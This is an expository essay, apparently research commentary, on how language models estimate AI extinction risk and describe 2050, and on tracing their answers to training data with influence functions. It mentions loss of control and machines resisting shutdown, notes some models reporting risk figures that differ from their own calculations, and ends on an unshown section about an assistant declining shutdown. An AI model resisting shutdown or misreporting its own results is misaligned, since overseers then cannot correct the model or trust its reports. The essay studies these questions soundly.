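The list of causes may also have affected the models' probabilities. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first number, so the descriptions of engineered pathogens, automated warfare and deceptive machines could have influenced even that number. The researchers' question had no such list, but the median was twice as high among those whose question named loss of control. If naming a cause has a similar effect on models, asking them the published question without the list might produce a median nearer 5%.

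### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

An earlier study, *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), found much less agreement between models. It asked 16 leading models of July 2024 for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The abstract gives the median as 12.5%, although the individual estimates in the paper have a median of 12.25%. The abstract also describes the estimates as closely aligned with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

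This is weak evidence of agreement, mainly because the two forecasts are for different years. The researchers' combined forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% for 2030, which is roughly the figure that Davide and colleagues should have compared with 12.25%.

The forecasts also concern different events. The models' prompt defined AGI as matching human abilities across a wide range of tasks, but said it would arrive only when an AI system had won a journalism prize under a human pen name, discovered an unexpected cancer treatment with colleagues who didn't know it was an AI, and run a multinational company for a year with record profits. A system could meet the survey's requirement of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but fail the prompt's conditions because it never entered a journalism competition.

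The prompt also gave the models a "base rate" of 1% for AGI by late 2030, and nine of the 16 updated it using Bayes' rule. One of them reached 3%, which requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 3. Another reached 47.6%, which requires evidence that multiplies them by about 90. Models that started from the same number therefore disagreed by as much as a factor of 30 about the strength of the evidence, so the position of the models' median is partly a matter of luck. Since 11 of the 16 answers lay between 5% and 15%, a wide range of expert figures would have seemed to match.

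Davide and colleagues concede much of this in the body of the paper, writing that a direct comparison of performance "would not even be appropriate" because the experts and the models had different instructions. Their analysis of the models' reasons is more useful for finding the sources of the forecasts. The reasons from seven of the 16 models included existing predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029, so some answers clearly drew on published forecasts.

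Newer evidence on dates is mostly informal. Shimabukuro (2025) asked eight chatbots when AI would surpass human intelligence and begin to improve itself, and ChatGPT answered 2040, give or take ten years. That is close to the 2042 that Zhu and Griffiths got from GPT-4 and to the 2040 that the researchers gave when the survey asked them for a year.

The options offered can change such answers a great deal. In one *AI Roundtable Poll* by Opper, Claude Opus 4.6 voted for AGI "within 50 years" and called a date within 10 years overconfident. When Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* offered single years, the same model argued for 2030. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 2029 in that debate, partly because the year matched Kurzweil's prediction, and dismissed 2030 as a round-number bias. In another Opper poll, both models were in a majority that predicted AGI after 2030. The polls may have defined AGI differently,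 and each gives only one answer per model, but differences this large make a single reported date hard to interpret.

Estimates of the danger show the same sensitivity. Opper asked five models to choose from set ranges for the probability that superintelligent AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Three chose 26–50% and two chose 1–10%, whereas almost no model in Kauk's study averaged more than about 16%. The preceding conversation can also shift the answer. In a 2024 post, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, a user describes getting that range after a long exchange. When the user started a new session with an excerpt from the exchange, Claude would not give a probability.

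### A long-range question outside AI

If models mainly repeat published expert figures, they should do so on other subjects too. The best test so far is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which repeated a 2019 study where 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. *Scalable Delphi* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each played a panel of five specialists.

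Under strong warming, the human panel's median for 2050 was a rise of 120 mm, while both models' medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, while Claude's was much closer to it and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The 2019 study appeared long before the models' training data ends, so a model that recalled its results should have come closer to 120 mm. But that number appears in few documents, unlike estimates of the risk from AI, which appear in a great many.

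The estimates also changed with new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements published after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The extinction question still lacks such a test, because Kauk did not vary the facts in the prompt.

Models match experts better on questions about the near future that come with a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated and human experts' estimates of the factors that determine the risk of ransomware attacks. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. In their replication of that study, Lorenz and Fritz note that the experts were given figures for the risk without AI, so people and models had the same starting point. Across the three studies they repeated, the models' estimates stayed close to people's near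 known baselines and diverged as the questions required more extrapolation.

The ransomware study also measured where the models' disagreement came from. In the first round, different specialist personas played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts read a summary of one another's arguments, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. A panel of specialists simulated by one model therefore gives close to a single opinion, even when its members argue with each other.

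### Where the 10% could come from

Rounding may well explain why the median is exactly 10.0%, even though Kauk invited the models to use as many decimal places as necessary. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of the confidence levels that models stated were multiples of 5%. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), ordinary human forecasters similarly favour multiples of 10%, while superforecasters use single percentage points. A model that rounded to the nearest 5% would answer 10% for any estimate between 7.5% and 12.5%. But such rounding moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain why almost all the models' answers are in the same small region of the scale.

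Post-training could explain the missing extremes. An assistant trained to avoid both alarming people and dismissing serious dangers would rarely answer 0.1% or 60%. Some evidence suggests that post-training can shift a model's general outlook. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored lower than people on all four scales, and they varied less. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, while the assistant made from it scored significantly lower on all three.

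That result comes from one pair of models and doesn't directly concern AI risk. It also suggests that post-training might raise estimates of danger instead of moderating them. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), by contrast, found that models favoured AI in advice about careers and investments. Changing a job title to an AI-related one, with all other details unchanged, raised their salary estimates by about 10%. A model that exaggerates AI's importance might exaggerate its dangers or play them down. Trained caution is therefore too vague an explanation to predict an extinction estimate of 10% in particular. It does predict that base models would give more varied estimates, but Kauk tested only chat, instruction and reasoning models.

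More expensive models gave higher estimates, which gives some support to the idea that models reason from facts. If more capable models understand AI better, their higher estimates could reflect that understanding, and Kauk leaves this possibility open. But expensive models may also have memorized more of their training data, including the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Models that answered at once gave nearly the same estimate as models that reasoned at length, which counts against the idea because it suggests that the figure was available before any reasoning.

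In Opper's open poll, 49 models were told to build their own mathematical models of catastrophic risk, without using published estimates or adjusting the result afterwards. The median answer was 21%. A higher median is not surprising, because the event was broader than extinction or disempowerment. The first 13 answers in the published list range from 1% to 64%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, almost the same as the researchers' 23.

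Part of this spread comes from the method. Most of the language models multiplied three or four probabilities, such as the chance that AGI is built and the chance that its goals are wrong. Multiplying three probabilities of 0.4 gives 6%, while three of 0.8 give 51%, so moderate differences in the inputs produce large differences in the answer. Davide and colleagues also required a mathematical or statistical model, and their 16 answers were much more scattered than Kauk's. This comparison is only suggestive because the three studies used different questions and language models.

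The calculations in the poll are also not always the source of the answers. GPT-5.5 pro reported a risk of 1% over 30 years. Its formula and inputs give

1 − exp(−10⁻⁵ × (e⁹ − 1)/0.3) ≈ 1 − exp(−0.27) ≈ 24%

Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% but reported 7%, citing uncertainty. Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8% but reported 12% after adding an allowance for rare disasters. Both models seem to have adjusted their results toward a target figure that did not come from their equations.

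If models were recalling the survey's published results for Kauk's question, their answers should cluster at the researchers' median or mean, not at 10%. But 10% is the researchers' median for the question about losing control, and it is also a common threshold for summarising their answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, uses the same threshold for the 2022 survey. Such sentences can be true even if nobody's estimate is 10%, but a text predictor trained on many of them will learn that "10%" often appears beside "human extinction" and "AI".

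The models' explanations help only a little here. Kauk searched them for words such as "survey", "experts" and "forecasters", and found at least one such word in 18% of them. This could undercount the use of surveys, since a model may use a survey figure without mentioning it, or mention it only in reasoning that the search did not cover. It could also overcount, because "experts disagree" would qualify. The required format also put the probability first and the explanation last, so if a model answers without prior reasoning, its explanation cannot have produced the number.

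Kauk favours a broader version of this idea, in which 10% is roughly an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. The published estimates make that plausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that leaders of AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10–25%, and that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of his risk estimate for this century to AI. Metaculus users put AI's contribution to extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3 points. An average of such figures could easily be 10%, but it could also be 7% or 15%, depending on how often each appears in the training data. The explanation is hard to refute without those counts.

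The explanation that models repeat a familiar figure from human writing also needs an extra step, because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the variety of what people write, not the average. Something must therefore have narrowed the answers, most likely post-training, which strongly concentrated models' answers to opinion polls in Santurkar and colleagues' study. On present evidence, a familiar figure made more uniform by post-training explains the 10% better than independent reasoning does. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether models still answer 10%, but only a developer could do that. An easier experiment would put the same question to the same models with and without Opper's instruction to calculate the answer. If the instruction alone scattered the answers as widely as the researchers', the agreement on 10% would be very unlikely to result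 from 241 similar calculations.

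## What models put into open descriptions of the future

A percentage leaves out most of what people want to know about the future, such as how they will work, learn and worship in 2050. Open descriptions cover these things and are also a better place to look for the influence of fiction. But researchers can't take the median of written descriptions, so they first have to turn them into something they can count.

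### Content analysis

The usual method is content analysis. Researchers collect many descriptions under the same conditions and write a coding scheme, which lists themes and gives rules for deciding whether a text contains each one. They apply the scheme to every text and report how often each theme occurs. The rules always leave room for judgement, so a second person should code at least some of the texts without knowing the first person's decisions.

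Raw agreement between two coders can look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder finds a theme in 81% of the texts. If both assigned the theme at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, of the texts. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

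### 108 descriptions of 2050

*ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, applies content analysis to 108 descriptions by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3. The prompts asked only for "a possible future in 2050", a probable one or a preferable one. Lantta had planned to start a new conversation for every description, but the results were too similar. Instead, Lantta asked for one future in each conversation and then, three times, for another of the same type. Some of the variety in the collection comes from these repeated requests, so a user who asks once will see less.

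The thesis is about religion and the "secular sacred", meaning non-religious ideas that people treat as specially valuable. Lantta counted six themes:

- digital humanism, which wants technology to serve people within ethical limits
- secular humanism, which values human welfare without appeal to religion
- transhumanism, which hopes to take people beyond their present limits and here includes telepathy and space colonies
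- holistic spirituality, which includes mindfulness and old healing traditions
- ecospirituality, which treats the connection with nature as sacred
- traditional culture and religion

The table gives the share of descriptions that contain each theme, with 36 descriptions of each type.

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism | 72% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
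| Secular humanism | 58% | 50% | 83% | 64% |
| Transhumanism | 69% | 67% | 50% | 62% |
| Holistic spirituality | 39% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Ecospirituality | 31% | 14% | 61% | 35% |
| Traditional culture and religion | 25% | 33% | 47% | 35% |

The models' probable and preferable futures differ, at least in their themes. The clearest difference is in ecospirituality, which appears in 5 of the 36 probable futures and 22 of the 36 preferable ones. That gap is 4.7 standard errors if all the descriptions are independent. They aren't, because each conversation produced four of them, but the gap is still about 2.4 standard errors if each conversation counts as one observation. The difference in transhumanism (24 probable futures and 18 preferable ones) is only 1.5 standard errors even if the descriptions are treated as independent, so it could easily be chance.

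Lantta's own significance test is less reliable because it treats every occurrence of a theme as independent of the others. It adds up the themes found in each type of future (106, 101 and 140) and gives a p-value of 0.02. Eleven descriptions contain all six themes, but only about two would if the themes occurred independently. Length may explain part of this clustering, because the descriptions run from about 200 to 800 words and longer ones have room for more themes.

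The coding has weaknesses too. Lantta describes no check by a second coder. The themes also came largely from reading the same 108 texts, so a close fit was to be expected. Lantta says they fitted the material "almost too well" and takes this as a sign that the models' ideas lack variety. The combinations of themes are better evidence of this. Six themes can combine in 64 ways, but three combinations account for 37 of the 108 descriptions. Two of those three contain transhumanism and one or both kinds of humanism, with nothing spiritual or traditional, and the third contains all six themes.

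The three models described broadly similar futures, except that traditional culture and religion appeared in 22 of ChatGPT's 36 descriptions, 15 of DeepSeek's and only one of Gemini's. The shorter length of Gemini's texts can't fully explain this difference, because they included transhumanism about as often as DeepSeek's did. Lantta mentions Ray Kurzweil's role at Google as a possible reason but calls the idea speculative.

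### The missing religion

The term "religion" occurs only three times across the 108 descriptions, and no term connected with Christianity occurs. One of the three passages is about new philosophies that blend ancient wisdom with science, and the other two praise tolerance between cultures.

Demographers expect religion to remain very common. Pew Research Center's *Number of Muslims Worldwide Expected to Nearly Equal Number of Christians* (2015) projects that the religiously unaffiliated will decline as a share of the world's population by 2050. In the report's figures, as quoted by Christianity Today (2015), Christians and Muslims together grow from 55% of humanity in 2010 to 61% in 2050. A later Pew Research Center analysis expects unaffiliated women to have 9% of all babies by the period 2055–2060. These projections assume that current trends continue, and a mass conversion in China, for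 example, would change them substantially.

When models leave religion out of a description of 2050, they may be predicting no change in it rather than a decline. Lantta considers this reading but prefers to call the omission a "representational silence" that comes from a secular, Western bias in the training data. But the people the thesis compares with the models mention religion nearly as little. Religion was not a main theme in US students' descriptions of the future or in interviews with Finnish students, and Lantta cites complaints that professional futurists ignore it. In British news media of the late 2000s, by contrast, 56% of references to religion, spirituality and the secular sacred were to conventional religion. The nearest equivalent in the models' descriptions is 11%, though the two studies defined their categories differently.

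The models seem to draw on writing about the future, which is mostly about technology, the environment and society. If they drew on everything people write about religion, more of it should appear in their descriptions. Asking the same models how many people will be religious in 2050 would test this. If their figures are close to Pew's, the omission comes from the genre of the answer and not from missing knowledge.

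### Whether the year matters

Every prompt in the Turku thesis named 2050, so it can't show whether the models would have described 2030 differently, though older models apparently would not have. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) asked for one-sentence scenarios about Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on 12 topics. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen for all three years. GPT-4 changed a few words, describing hydrogen as a "mainstream" energy carrier by 2030 and a "vital" one by 2040.

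Kozachek also collected 1,080 human scenarios from 238 reports, mostly by public institutions, and asked 42 experts to distinguish them from the models' scenarios. The experts could not, and they rated the human scenarios as the least human-like. This suggests that the models had learned the style of institutional foresight well, but not that more should change in thirty years than in ten. However, one-sentence scenarios leave little room for either style or change, and the prompts included three human scenarios as examples. The models are also several generations old. The experiment would be worth repeating with full-length descriptions, because readers of a scenario for 2050 assume that the date affected its content.

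### Hopeful futures and mild conflicts

Lantta found the great majority of the descriptions hopeful, some excessively so. The young adults in the US and Finnish studies were pessimistic about the world, even when they expected their own lives to improve. The difference is large, although Lantta judged the tone by reading and did not quantify it.

Models also avoid serious trouble in stories that aren't about the future. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 short stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. In nearly all of them, somebody lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and fixes this by organising a community event. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional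 dances. The stories contain almost no romance and tone down real conflicts.

Gpt-4o-mini's stories favor tradition, while the models in the Turku results fill the world with new technology. Gpt-4o-mini's small size may explain the difference, as may its prompt, which asked for a "potential" story from a named country and so invited national heritage. More likely, models have a default for each kind of text rather than a general tendency toward stability or change, and both defaults include a modest problem, cooperative people and a satisfactory ending. If this explanation is right, a researcher testing whether a model favors change will get opposite answers from a story and a scenario.

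Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked for the source of such idealised pictures. They had eight models invent people and play them in group chats. Farm workers and others in elementary occupations make up 40.2% of the world's workforce, but the models gave such jobs to only 0.7% to 6.4% of their characters. Professionals make up 10.4% of the workforce but were 27% to 62% of the characters. The characters' conversations were more positive and more repetitive than real ones.

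Both stages of training could contribute to this. In a large collection of scanned books, Bian and colleagues found that farm and elementary jobs make up only 1.7% of mentions of occupations, and professional jobs 52.2%. The societies that models describe are therefore much closer to those in books than to the actual workforce, at least for the lowest-paid jobs. Preference data, which developers use in post-training, favoured positive and repetitive replies. These results are about the present, but the same two influences would make descriptions of 2050 cheerful and full of professionals. Comparing a base model's descriptions with those of its assistant would show how much of the cheerfulness post-training adds, but Lantta used only finished assistants.

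### AI as the cause of every change

*Speculative futures of education* (Wong, 2025), an article in *Discover Education*, examines utopian and dystopian futures for schools described by three chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1). The utopias emphasise equity, collaboration and sustainability, and the dystopias emphasise inequity, control and the loss of individuality. AI is frequently the central cause of change in these scenarios. The conference version, *Exploring Educational Futures* (2025), reports that AI personalises lessons and widens access in the good futures, while the bad ones feature surveillance and standardised teaching.

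Wong attributes this to assumptions built into the chatbots. But people writing about education in 2025 also wrote a lot about AI, and a model could have learned from them. To distinguish between the two explanations, we need a case in which AI's real importance is known.

Trabelsi and colleagues provide two such cases in their study of pro-AI bias. Jobs with AI-related titles pay 2.7% more than closely matched jobs, but such a title alone raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes award, by about 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes, so general enthusiasm for computing is an unlikely explanation. All 11 models erred in the same direction on both tasks.

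The bias looks far larger when models give open advice. Trabelsi and colleagues asked models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (its average position when listed was 1.23). No benchmark exists for how often AI should appear in such lists. The prompts also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

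Ranking can also turn a small preference into a total one. Suppose a model gives AI a 40% chance of being the best field to study, and each of three other fields a 20% chance. At temperature 0, the setting in this experiment, AI will come first every time. Similarly, a model that only slightly overrates AI's importance might still make it the main cause of change in every description of the future, because each scenario needs a main cause and AI is always the most likely candidate.

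The LEAP experts expect AI's impact by 2040 to be about as large as electricity's, so a future with a lot of AI in it is consistent with expert opinion. But a set of a hundred scenarios in which AI causes everything is not consistent with it, even if each is plausible, because the set leaves out futures that depend mostly on something else. Pew's religious projections, for example, depend mainly on birth rates, the age of populations and people changing their religion.

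It is unclear how far the bias in salaries and advice carries over to descriptions of 2050. To find out, researchers could adapt the title experiment. They could describe what a new teaching system does and costs, call it an AI system in one version and ordinary software in another, and ask a model how much it will improve school results by 2050. If the model predicted a larger improvement for the AI system, the word "AI" would be responsible for the difference.

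Some evidence suggests that the descriptions also follow technical writing. In *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, the futures anthropologist Pink (2025) responds to a long exchange in which chatbots discussed how AI could help us understand life in 2050. The chatbots warned against treating technology as the solution to everything, then proposed mostly technological solutions. To Pink, they sounded like computer scientists. This is one reader's judgement, and the question was already about AI, but it suggests that the descriptions have a source other than fiction.

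### What would show the influence of fiction

A space colony in a model's description is weak evidence that the model is following fiction, because space colonies appear in company manifestos and futurist reports as well as novels. The same is true of loss of control, which most models in Kauk's study named as the most likely cause of extinction. To show that descriptions follow fiction, researchers would have to apply one coding scheme to the models' texts and to four kinds of human text: science fiction, futurist reports, expert scenarios and accounts by ordinary people. They could then compare how often each theme appears and see which kind of human text the models' descriptions most resemble.

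Themes are useful for this only if their rates differ between the human sources. If a share w of a model's descriptions followed fiction and the rest followed futurist reports, each theme should appear at the rate

w × (rate in fiction) + (1 − w) × (rate in reports)

The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Theme | Science fiction | Futurist reports | Model, if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
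| Machines turn on their makers | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| An identifiable villain | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| A list of recommended policies | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Plentiful clean energy | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A rate of 20% for rebellious machines would suggest that w is 0.2, but many other explanations would fit a single number. A better test would check whether the same w also predicts how often the villains and the policies appear. If a model's descriptions included the machines but no villains or policies, no mixture of the two sources would account for them. Mentions of clean energy, however frequent, would not help us estimate w.

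The coding scheme should come from all the sources together, because Lantta's themes came mostly from model descriptions and would probably fit any human text less well. The coders shouldn't know who wrote each text. Most of Lantta's descriptions are bullet points under headings, which already look more like a consultant's report than a novel, so it would be sensible to cut all the texts into short summaries of events before coding them. Base models are worth testing too, in case post-training removes villains from the descriptions.

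Even a good match with a novel would leave some doubt about the source, because a report could have repeated the novel's theme and the model could have learned it from the report. Incidental details would be more convincing than broad themes. Someone writing a report might discuss machines that resist being switched off, but would have no reason to repeat a minor plot twist from a particular story.

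### Which comparisons exist

No published study seems to have run the whole test, but several have done parts of it. The method works on a large scale. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human stories and gave the prompts to five recent models. A language model then answered 304 questions about each of the 61,608 human and model-written stories, such as how openly the story states its moral. On a sample of 240 answers, the model's average kappa with human coders was 0.84.

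The model stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy, single plots, while the human ones have more flashbacks and moral ambiguity. A classifier using only such narrative features could tell human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that weights performance on each group equally. If models write even fiction in an unusual way, their descriptions of 2050 may not closely resemble human science fiction, whatever they learned from it, which makes fiction's influence harder to detect. Science fiction written by the same models would be a useful fifth group in the test. Russell and colleagues supplied the premise of every story, though, so their results don't show which futures a model would choose.

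Other comparisons with human fiction also focus on how models tell stories. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that models create more stereotyped characters than human writers do and usually give them a definite ending. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) found that models emphasise the atmosphere of a place, while human authors show characters acting in it. Their human texts came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so the age of the texts may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that human stories contain more themes than model stories written to the same prompts.

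*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compares chains of stories in which each new story builds on earlier ones. Chains written only by AI tended to converge on space, a motif of futuristic fiction, while human chains stayed closer to the original story. Models evidently have plenty of fiction to learn from, since *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an estimate that a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. But the AI chains were storytelling, so they don't show that a model draws on fiction when someone asks it for a probable future.

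Kozachek's collection of 1,080 expert scenarios is ready to use. Kozachek compared its wording with the models' output and found that they shared 60% of single words, 20% of word pairs and almost no three-word sequences. This makes direct copying unlikely, but a model can repeat a theme in new words. Nobody seems to have coded the themes.

*Speculative futures of artificial intelligence in education* (Gidiotis, 2026) collected short scenarios from 69 less specialised writers, all teachers, students or researchers at Swedish universities. Because Gidiotis asked specifically about AI, we can't use these scenarios to compare how often people and the chatbots in Wong's study make AI the centre of change. The two studies also used different coding schemes.

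Futurist writing is the closest match so far. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses 14 texts by leading figures in the AI industry, and 10 of them combine an almost utopian future with the belief that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Lantta noticed a similar optimism and technological determinism in nearly all of the models' descriptions. *Mapping Technological Futures* (2025), which text-mines a much larger body of writing about technology, also finds far more optimism than pessimism. Again, the studies use different schemes, and post-training alone might make the models optimistic.

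*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts three futurist visions of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents it mainly as a threat to human existence. The investor Marc Andreessen expects accelerating technology to make life dramatically better, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants a just future designed with the people the industry has excluded. The other idea Lantta found almost everywhere in the models' descriptions was cultural diversity. The descriptions therefore combine Andreessen's confidence in technology with something like DAIR's concern for inclusion, and mostly leave out the threat to human existence.

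## Tracing a single answer to training documents

Researchers use training data attribution to try to identify which documents in the corpus affected a particular output. Text matching can show that a model may have copied an answer. Similarity retrieval finds documents that resemble the answer, but a model's description of 2050 can closely resemble a novel that had no effect on it. Influence functions estimate which documents made the answer more probable.

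### Matching, retrieval and influence

Text matching needs only the answer and a searchable copy of the corpus. It finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus and returns the documents that contain them. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. If an answer contained a whole sentence from the abstract of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the match would be strong evidence of copying. Short matches are weak evidence, because phrases such as "in the coming decades" appear in a great many documents. A paraphrase may produce no match, even if the model learned the idea from a single page.

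Similarity retrieval starts from the same materials but returns a ranked list of documents. A classic method, BM25, scores each document by adding up weights for the words it shares with the answer. Rare words get more weight, roughly ln(C/n), where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a word found in 100,000 gets 2.3. So in a sentence about a 10% risk of extinction, "extinction" would probably count for far more than "10%".

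Other retrieval methods can find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model designed to let users look up training data similar to any part of its output. But a document's similarity to an answer is weak evidence that it caused the answer. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the answer.

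Influence functions require the prompt, the answer, the model's parameters and the candidate documents. They score each document by estimating how the answer's probability would change if that document had slightly more weight in training.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a strong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Answer, corpus | Shared passages and where they occur | The model may have copied this wording |
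| Similarity retrieval | Answer, corpus | Documents ranked by resemblance | These documents say something similar |
| Influence functions | Prompt, answer, model, candidate documents | A positive or negative score for each document | Training on these documents changed the answer's probability |

A document can support an answer without having helped to produce it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, the search for data that shaped the model. Someone who wants to know whether 10% is a reasonable estimate of extinction risk needs corroborative attribution, but finding where a model's 10% came from requires contributive attribution, and only influence functions address that question directly.

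### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose a model with parameters θ trains on N documents, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on document z, a measure of how badly it predicts that document. Training looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. At that minimum, the average gradient (the vector of first derivatives) is zero:

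(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = 0

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift to θ(ε), where the new total gradient is zero:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ* in each direction. In a direction where the loss rises sharply, one document can't move the parameters far, because that would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus too much.

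Let f be the output of interest, usually the logarithm of the answer's probability. By the chain rule, the influence of document z on f is

−∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient points in the direction that would make the model worse at predicting the document, and the minus sign reverses it. The inverse Hessian converts this reversed gradient into a change in the parameters. The output's gradient then gives the effect of that change on the answer. To estimate the effect of removing a document, we multiply its influence by −1/N, because each document originally had a weight of 1/N.

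We can check how good the estimate is on a toy model with one parameter, θ. The model trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(z − θ)² for each number z, so the best value of θ is their mean, 3. The gradient of the loss for the 6 is θ − z = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The model outputs θ, so the gradient of the output is 1. The influence of the 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. To predict the effect of removing the 6, we multiply its influence by −1/3, which gives a change of −1 and moves θ from 3 to 2. Retraining the model on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

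The prediction has the right direction but only two thirds of the right size. With an extra weight of ε on the 6, the exact solution is

θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε) / (1 + ε)

The influence function extends a straight line from ε = 0, using the curve's slope there, but the curve bends on the way to ε = −1/3. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the loss's curvature, which limits how far the estimate moves, and the straight line doesn't account for this. For a mean of N numbers, the predicted change is (N − 1)/N of the true one, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

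The error remains when we remove a large share of the data. If we remove both the 2 and the 6, the separate predicted changes of +1/3 and −1 bring the estimate to 2.33, but retraining gives 1. Matlin and colleagues point out that in language models, too, the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of the group. This matters for any claim that surveys or science fiction caused an answer, because such a claim is about a group of documents.

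### Approximations for large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, first made the calculation practical for models with billions of parameters. They had to depart from the derivation in several ways, each of which affects what a score means.

A language model has no single best set of parameters, and developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a related matrix and added a small constant that guarantees an inverse. The score now estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned a little more from one document, with a penalty for moving its parameters or changing its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this extra training with penalties, but left open how well it represents training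 as a whole. Retraining from scratch without the document could have a different effect, particularly if the document mattered early in training.

The matrix would also have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues treated each layer as independent of the others and approximated its part of the matrix using two much smaller matrices. They calculated influence only through the layers that process each word's representation separately, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between words.

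Processing the documents then took the most computation. Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model, and would have to be repeated for each new answer. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little computation, but it excludes passages that express the same idea in different words. The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages and score each one for many queries at once. This avoids the bias toward shared wording, but it covers only a fraction of the corpus, so some of the most influential passages were probably never examined.

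### The assistant that declined to be shut down

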